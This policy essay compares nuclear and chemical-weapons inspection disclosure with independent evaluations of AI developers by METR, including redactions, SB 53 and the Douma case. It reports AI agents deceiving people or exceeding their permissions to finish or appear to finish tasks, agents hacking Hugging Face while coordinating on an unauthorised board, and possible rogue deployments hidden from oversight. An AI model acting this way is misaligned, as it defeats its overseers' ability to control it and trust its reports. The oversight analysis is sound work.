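The IAEA is stricter because it generally names states with serious unresolved problems in its reports. The Trends Report has no equivalent practice. The institute names models in some separate publications, such as its August 2026 account of what Mythos 5 did on the live internet. Naming them is useful to the public, but each named result also gives readers another clue to which models produced the anonymous ones.

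### California's yearly summary of incidents

From 1 January 2027, California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to send the governor and the legislature a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the "critical safety incidents" it has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law also exempts the underlying incident reports from public records requests.

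The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- one of the catastrophic risks defined in the law causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

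These definitions are demanding, so the first summary may contain very few incidents or none. A count of zero would expose nobody, but it wouldn't mean that nothing had gone wrong, since many worrying failures don't meet the definitions. For example, the unauthorised access that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 may not count.

If the summary listed a single case of deception and only one company had publicly described such a case, readers would attribute it to that company, perhaps wrongly. The law doesn't require a published figure to cover a minimum number of companies or incidents. The office could combine categories to protect a developer, but a figure like "two incidents of various kinds" would be too vague to help anyone prevent another.

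### Douma and the trust that secret evidence requires

A reader who can't see the evidence has to trust the people who have seen it. Readers have some good reasons to trust the IAEA and the OPCW. Their inspectors come from many countries, their methods are largely public, and governments with their own intelligence can object to a false finding. Inspectors can object too, as some did in the OPCW's investigation of an attack in Syria.

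On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that the Syrian army was besieging. Videos showed bodies in an apartment building and a gas cylinder on its roof. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed several of its sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the town. Syria and Russia said rebels had staged the scene.

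The OPCW's fact-finding team had authority to establish whether anyone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had done so. On 1 March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon.

That May a group of academics who doubted the official account published a leaked engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had worked in Douma. Henderson thought the two cylinders found there were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. In November WikiLeaks published a June 2018 email in which another inspector, later identified as Brendan Whelan, complained that an edited draft of the team's interim report misrepresented the evidence. Whelan objected that the draft left out both how low the levels of chlorinated compounds in the samples were and that the victims' symptoms didn't fit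 chlorine. Leaked minutes showed that toxicologists the OPCW consulted had raised the same doubt about the symptoms.

Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, ordered an inquiry, which reported in February 2020 that both inspectors had breached confidentiality. Arias said Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and had not seen all the evidence, and that Whelan had left in August 2018, before the team did most of its analysis. He regarded them as individuals who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", rather than as whistleblowers. The OPCW had consulted three outside engineering experts, whose work supported the final report.

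The two inspectors disputed this account of their roles. They and their supporters wanted the OPCW to let all the inspectors involved discuss the science, and complained that the inquiry had investigated the leak instead. They were right about the inquiry, since under the OPCW's rules such an investigation establishes whether someone broke confidentiality and how much damage the breach caused. Its result therefore isn't evidence about how the cylinders got there.

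The OPCW returned to that question with the team that had already attributed the Ltamenah attacks to the Syrian air force. After a two-year investigation, the team reported in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. One released chlorine rapidly into the apartment building and killed 43 people, whom the investigators had identified. They had examined 70 samples and 66 witness statements and modelled how the cylinders fell and how the gas spread. They also investigated the claim that rebels had staged the attack and found no concrete evidence for it. Syria and Russia rejected the report.

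Outsiders could check part of this. The OPCW's 2019 report describes where the samples came from and which chemicals the laboratories found, and includes photographs and diagrams of the cylinders and the damaged roofs. The research group Forensic Architecture, working with *The New York Times*, had already built a three-dimensional model of the scene from public videos and concluded that the damage fitted a cylinder dropped from the air. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the OPCW's published simulations to argue that the damage didn't fit that explanation, and anyone with the right training can compare the two arguments.

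But outsiders couldn't question the witnesses or rerun the engineers' full calculations. The 2019 report also left out the concentrations of the chlorinated compounds, which were central to Whelan's complaint. Defenders of the report reply that inspectors took their samples two weeks or more after the attack, when the remaining traces would reveal little about how much gas there had been. That is a reasonable answer, but the OPCW could have published the figures with it.

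The evidence now strongly favours the OPCW's conclusion. After President Assad fell, medics from Douma told Agence France-Presse that his security services had pressured them into denying the chemical attack. But the OPCW made its finding harder to trust than necessary. It could have published the inspectors' objections in 2019 with a technical reply. The public first read them in leaked documents, and for months the OPCW's most detailed response was about who had leaked them.

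## Which layers of disclosure carry over to AI

The OPCW could publish a finding on Douma while keeping its evidence confidential because a treaty already specified who could read what. In 2026 the private evaluator METR tried a similar arrangement with four AI developers, based only on agreements with the companies.

### How METR's Frontier Risk Report worked

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines the AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks largely on its own. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

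METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report about all four. The public report covers the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. Because the exercise assesses companies rather than individual models, METR can repeat it without waiting for a model release.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made minor changes for accuracy or to add information. This was an improvement on the GPT-5 evaluation, whose text OpenAI had to approve. But each company could still remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself.

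A company could also leave silently at any point before it approved non-public information for the report. As with the invented group of 100 developers, readers can't tell whether the four companies in the report are all the companies that started. METR names Amazon on its website among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but Amazon isn't one of the four. The website may well be referring to separate work, though readers can't rule out that Amazon started and then withdrew.

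The report opens with a redaction statement, in which METR says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR decided what counted as important and admits that this judgment was subjective. It also admits that companies removed some interesting details supporting its main claims, and that it didn't always mention these removals. Readers therefore have METR's assurance that the missing details wouldn't have changed its mind, but a more sceptical reader might have given them more weight.

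METR says it offered silent withdrawal and contested few redactions partly because it needs good relations with the companies. It also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but writes that it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability". From these admissions, readers can at least tell that the report probably errs towards saying too little about individual companies.

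### What the report concluded

METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one but could not have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

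According to the same update, agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided their progress took little effort to check. They were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgment. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

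This conclusion is easier to prove wrong than Anthropic's judgment that a risk is "very low". Evidence that agents at one of the four companies had kept a large deployment hidden through a serious investigation that March would show that METR was mistaken. But the public finding covers all four companies together, so it doesn't show which company was most exposed.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk reports

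Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR also reviewed the arguments in three assessments that Anthropic wrote itself. In the two reviews about sabotage by models, METR also judged what Anthropic had cut from the public version.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and sample data from earlier tests of the model's alignment. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that training had not silently reduced a dangerous capability. Anthropic's answers remain private. METR hoped to check them by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one interview before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

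The list led to an important correction. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which would make its reasoning look safer than it is. Anthropic revised parts of the report, a correction that nobody with only the public version could have prompted.

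METR assessed the redactions by their scope, the reasons Anthropic gave, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the redacted text was relevant to any disagreement. It found them small and justified. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how Anthropic's models differed across generations, including an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, the public report described the kind of information Anthropic had shared on this. METR could not verify the estimate.

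METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR said one of these contained only other commercially sensitive information. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR thought the label should also mention the company's operational security. METR also said Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These objections did not change the findings, but a company has less reason to apply a label too broadly if it expects someone to check each one.

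These checks covered only text that Anthropic had cut from the report, and the report had never included a good deal of relevant information. METR asked more than two dozen questions and did not assess whether the answers belonged in the public version. One answer revealed flaws in a test of whether the model could secretly complete a harmful side task. The model had probably done worse on the test than Anthropic reported, which was slightly reassuring, but the flaws made METR a little more worried that other experiments had undetected problems.

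METR agreed with the low-risk conclusion in all three reviews but disputed parts of the argument for it. In 2025, it thought Opus 4 could in theory be acting on misaligned motives that never appeared in its written reasoning. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR objected that the model might have behaved well because it recognised tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities.

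The May 2026 review found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and that evidence contained a small but revealing error. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%. Five people initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

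METR published two versions of that review, one of the report it received and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections, and recommends reading the first. A reader who saw only the corrected report and the milder review would underestimate METR's contribution.

### Deeper access and heavier redactions

METR had tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026, but by 5 December it had listed no second Frontier Risk Report on its website. Its outside investigations that summer and autumn each covered only one company.

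In July, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. The incident seems to fit METR's prediction in May that rogue deployments would soon become harder to stop. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

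OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their redaction statement, much like the one in the Frontier Risk Report, covers what OpenAI removed from their text, but readers can't learn from it what the investigators would have found in the days before and after. In an online comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader wanted lawmakers to require such investigations after sufficiently severe incidents.

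Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*), and Anthropic can't veto publication of its risk analysis. Five days later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication.

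The most revealing case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from November, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster.

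| METR's work | Company's control over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Review before publication | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Could redact its own information or leave silently | Some supporting details, none important to the conclusions unless noted |
| Review on automated research, May 2026 | Could veto or redact | Nothing |
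| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Could redact | Nothing important to the conclusions unless noted |
| Review on misalignment, October 2026 | Could veto or redact | Nothing |
| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Could redact | Most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic removed nothing from the reviews it could have vetoed, which discussed reports it had already prepared for publication. The heaviest cuts came in METR's November report, which Anthropic could not veto. For that report, METR worked from the company's own training data, much of which a competitor would like to see. Deeper access probably improved METR's judgment, but it also left outsiders less able to check that judgment.

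In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether people might lose control of AI, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. Published evidence would let companies copy each other's precautions and let outside scientists, who gain less from rapid progress, form their own views. It would also help people tell good evaluators from lenient ones.

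A strong objection to copying the IAEA's short findings is that an AI evaluator's methods may be new in each report, so readers need more of the evidence to judge how far to trust a verdict. When the IAEA states that a country's declared nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, specialists know roughly what work supports that finding, even though they can't see the files.

### Krawec's ratings, and what public sources can check

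Krawec looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. The ratings of these equivalents take into account how hard a tool would be to build, whether it needs international cooperation, who would be willing to use it, and how soon. Krawec discusses three in detail, rating a database of public information high, voluntary reporting medium and hardware inventories low.

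The IAEA's database automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear technology twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts confirm or discard it. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build an AI version quickly because they would need no permission from governments or developers. The high rating is justified, and parts of such a system already exist. For example, Epoch AI publishes data on models and data centres, and the AI Incident Database collects reports of harm.

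But Krawec's feasibility rating doesn't measure how much the database would reveal. Much of the benefit the IAEA gets from public information comes from comparing it with what a state has declared. AI developers declare much less, and a public database would have contained nothing about Anthropic's internal Model 2 until the company chose to disclose it.

The medium rating for voluntary reporting should be split into two ratings. Under the IAEA's scheme, states can report things their agreements don't require, such as some exports of uranium concentrate, or report more often than required. Krawec suggests that AI developers could similarly report incidents, outside audits and the results of attempts to break their safeguards. Some of this reporting now seems more likely than "medium" implies, because California and the EU have made parts of it compulsory. Anthropic also signed a White House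 accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators.

Voluntary reporting deserves a lower rating as a way of finding out what a developer would rather not say. A state's voluntary reports to the IAEA supplement compulsory accounts, which the agency still has if the voluntary reports stop. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had no compulsory figures to use in place of that check.

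That episode also supports the low rating for hardware inventories. Anthropic has let evaluators into its offices but still counts information about computing power among its commercial secrets. The EU AI Act makes a start by requiring developers to document the computing power they used to train a model. But a list of machines would be much more useful than a total for one model, because an inspector can check the list by counting the machines.

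Evaluators can check findings against public sources without a contract. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a risky field of science. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A model used only inside the company has no such public record, so evaluators can't make this check for some of the models that matter most. The IAEA has a similar problem with hidden plants, but satellites can photograph a building and inspectors can find uranium dust.

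### Graded access and penalties for leaks

Contracts can reproduce the OPCW's rules on how staff handle classified documents. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a developer's non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename.

The OPCW's guarantee that every member state receives the evidence it needs is harder to reproduce, because METR's contracts with developers don't entitle any government to read the private reports. A developer could agree to let governments read them, but it could choose only the friendliest governments. Graded access also can't show whether the evidence is complete. If a developer never gives a test result to the evaluator, the evaluator can't show it to readers at any level of access.

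The OPCW can punish staff who leak secrets. A contract with an AI evaluator can provide for damages and an end to access, and American law already makes stealing trade secrets a crime. An evaluator that depends on access probably fears losing it most. But the same threat may discourage an employee from revealing that a published finding misrepresents the evidence. The contract should therefore allow employees to take such complaints to an outside body, such as a regulator, without breaking confidentiality.

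Penalties also do little to deter outsiders. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A body holding the secrets of four rival developers would attract more capable attackers, and no contract with the developers would deter them.

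### Someone who reads all the evidence

The IAEA's analysts can question a state's declarations because a treaty obliges the state to provide them and answer questions about them. Contracts can also be useful, since METR got similar results as an outside reader working under one. It found the unanswered survey question and prompted Anthropic to reconsider what it had said about training.

However, a contract gives the evaluator only what the developer agrees to. OpenAI chose the dates for the Hugging Face investigation, and Anthropic could cancel a check halfway through. An evaluator can reduce this problem by insisting on the right to publish a list of the requests the developer refused. METR disclosed the cancelled check, so readers know about that gap, but they would still not know about evidence the evaluator had never heard of.

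An evaluator's competence and independence are separate questions. Proficiency tests like those for chemical laboratories could check competence. Developers could copy the OPCW's use of two laboratories by giving two evaluators the same evidence and having them write their conclusions separately. This would also help with personal conflicts of interest. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. That was a sensible precaution, but the reviewer came from the same organization.

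### Redaction statements and "unable to conclude"

AI evaluators are better than nuclear inspectors at telling the public how much their conclusions depend on confidential material. The IAEA's public Statement gives no estimate of this, so the public has to rely on the agency's Board of Governors to object. METR has no such board, so it tells readers directly.

A contract can let an evaluator state whether the developer redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it, if the evaluator secures that right before it sees the evidence. METR had this right with Anthropic in November. The statements seem informative, since the one in May was mostly reassuring and the one in November was not. But readers can't learn from a statement what the missing evidence contains or whether the evaluator interpreted it correctly. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible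 interpretations.

Evaluators could make the statements more useful by adding what they would conclude from the published evidence alone, so that readers can see how much they are taking on trust. METR did something close to this in May, when it wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

Standard wording is fairly easy to copy, but it does less for AI because the IAEA's phrases refer to agreements in which states have promised something specific. In its reviews, METR already grades Anthropic's claims on a scale that includes "agree", "mostly agree" and "uncertain". For example, it was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. An evaluator can adopt such a scale on its own, as long as the developer can't veto the result.

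The grading scale has to stay the same from one report to the next. In October 2025 METR called its middle grade for the quality of an argument "non-critical", and in 2026 it renamed the grade "significant issue(s)". The definitions are similar, but a casual reader would think the later reports much worse. "Unable to conclude" also needs a stated reason, because the developer may have refused access or the science may not yet offer strong enough tests. Even with consistent wording, two evaluators might require different amounts of evidence before writing "agree".

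### One finding in three versions

Anthropic's August risk report shows how public and private versions can differ when only the public one has to make sense to outsiders. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

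METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence may have been true, but it hid how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about which side of two it was on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in the August report posed low risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

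Suppose METR had issued its November finding in three versions, with the middle one going to governments, as happens at the IAEA. The wording below, the expiry date and the arrangement for officials are invented. The other details come from Bot Mutiny's and Brinsa's accounts of the assessment.

| Reader | Text |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions give 1.1 to 2.9. One indicator in the company's private report implies 1.97. We attach its training measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress and our interview notes. Staff disagree about how much of the increase comes from AI. We guess 80%. The company cancelled our check of how it divides computing power. |
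| Governments | Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Neither 1.3 nor 3 times would surprise us. We guess that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. In August the company's private estimate of AI's effect was just below a factor of 2. It cancelled our check of how it divides computing power. Officials may read the training measures at its offices. |
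| Public | Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but the figure could be 1.3 or 3. We are unable to conclude whether AI alone has doubled the pace. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that influenced us most. The published benchmark analysis supports anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic cancelled one planned check, on how it divides computing power. This finding describes October 2026 and expires on 31 January 2027. |

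"Unable to conclude" follows from the numbers. If the company is improving its models *r* times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1 + 0.8(*r* − 1). That factor is 1.24 if *r* is 1.3, 1.8 if *r* is 2, and 2.6 if *r* is 3, so it could be above or below 2 even if the 80% is correct.

The public version names Anthropic because there are too few frontier developers for anonymity to protect it. It also gives the range in the same sentence as the estimate, since journalists may not quote a second sentence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the real finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier and left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

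Governments could check this finding as the IAEA's governors check the Safeguards Statement. An official who had read the middle version would notice if the public one claimed that the factor was safely below 2, and could ask to see the training measures. If Anthropic had given METR wrong measures, all three versions would repeat the error, and the official would need power to examine the company's original records, which METR's contract can't provide. In Europe the Commission could use its right to demand information, while in the United States officials would have to ask Anthropic.
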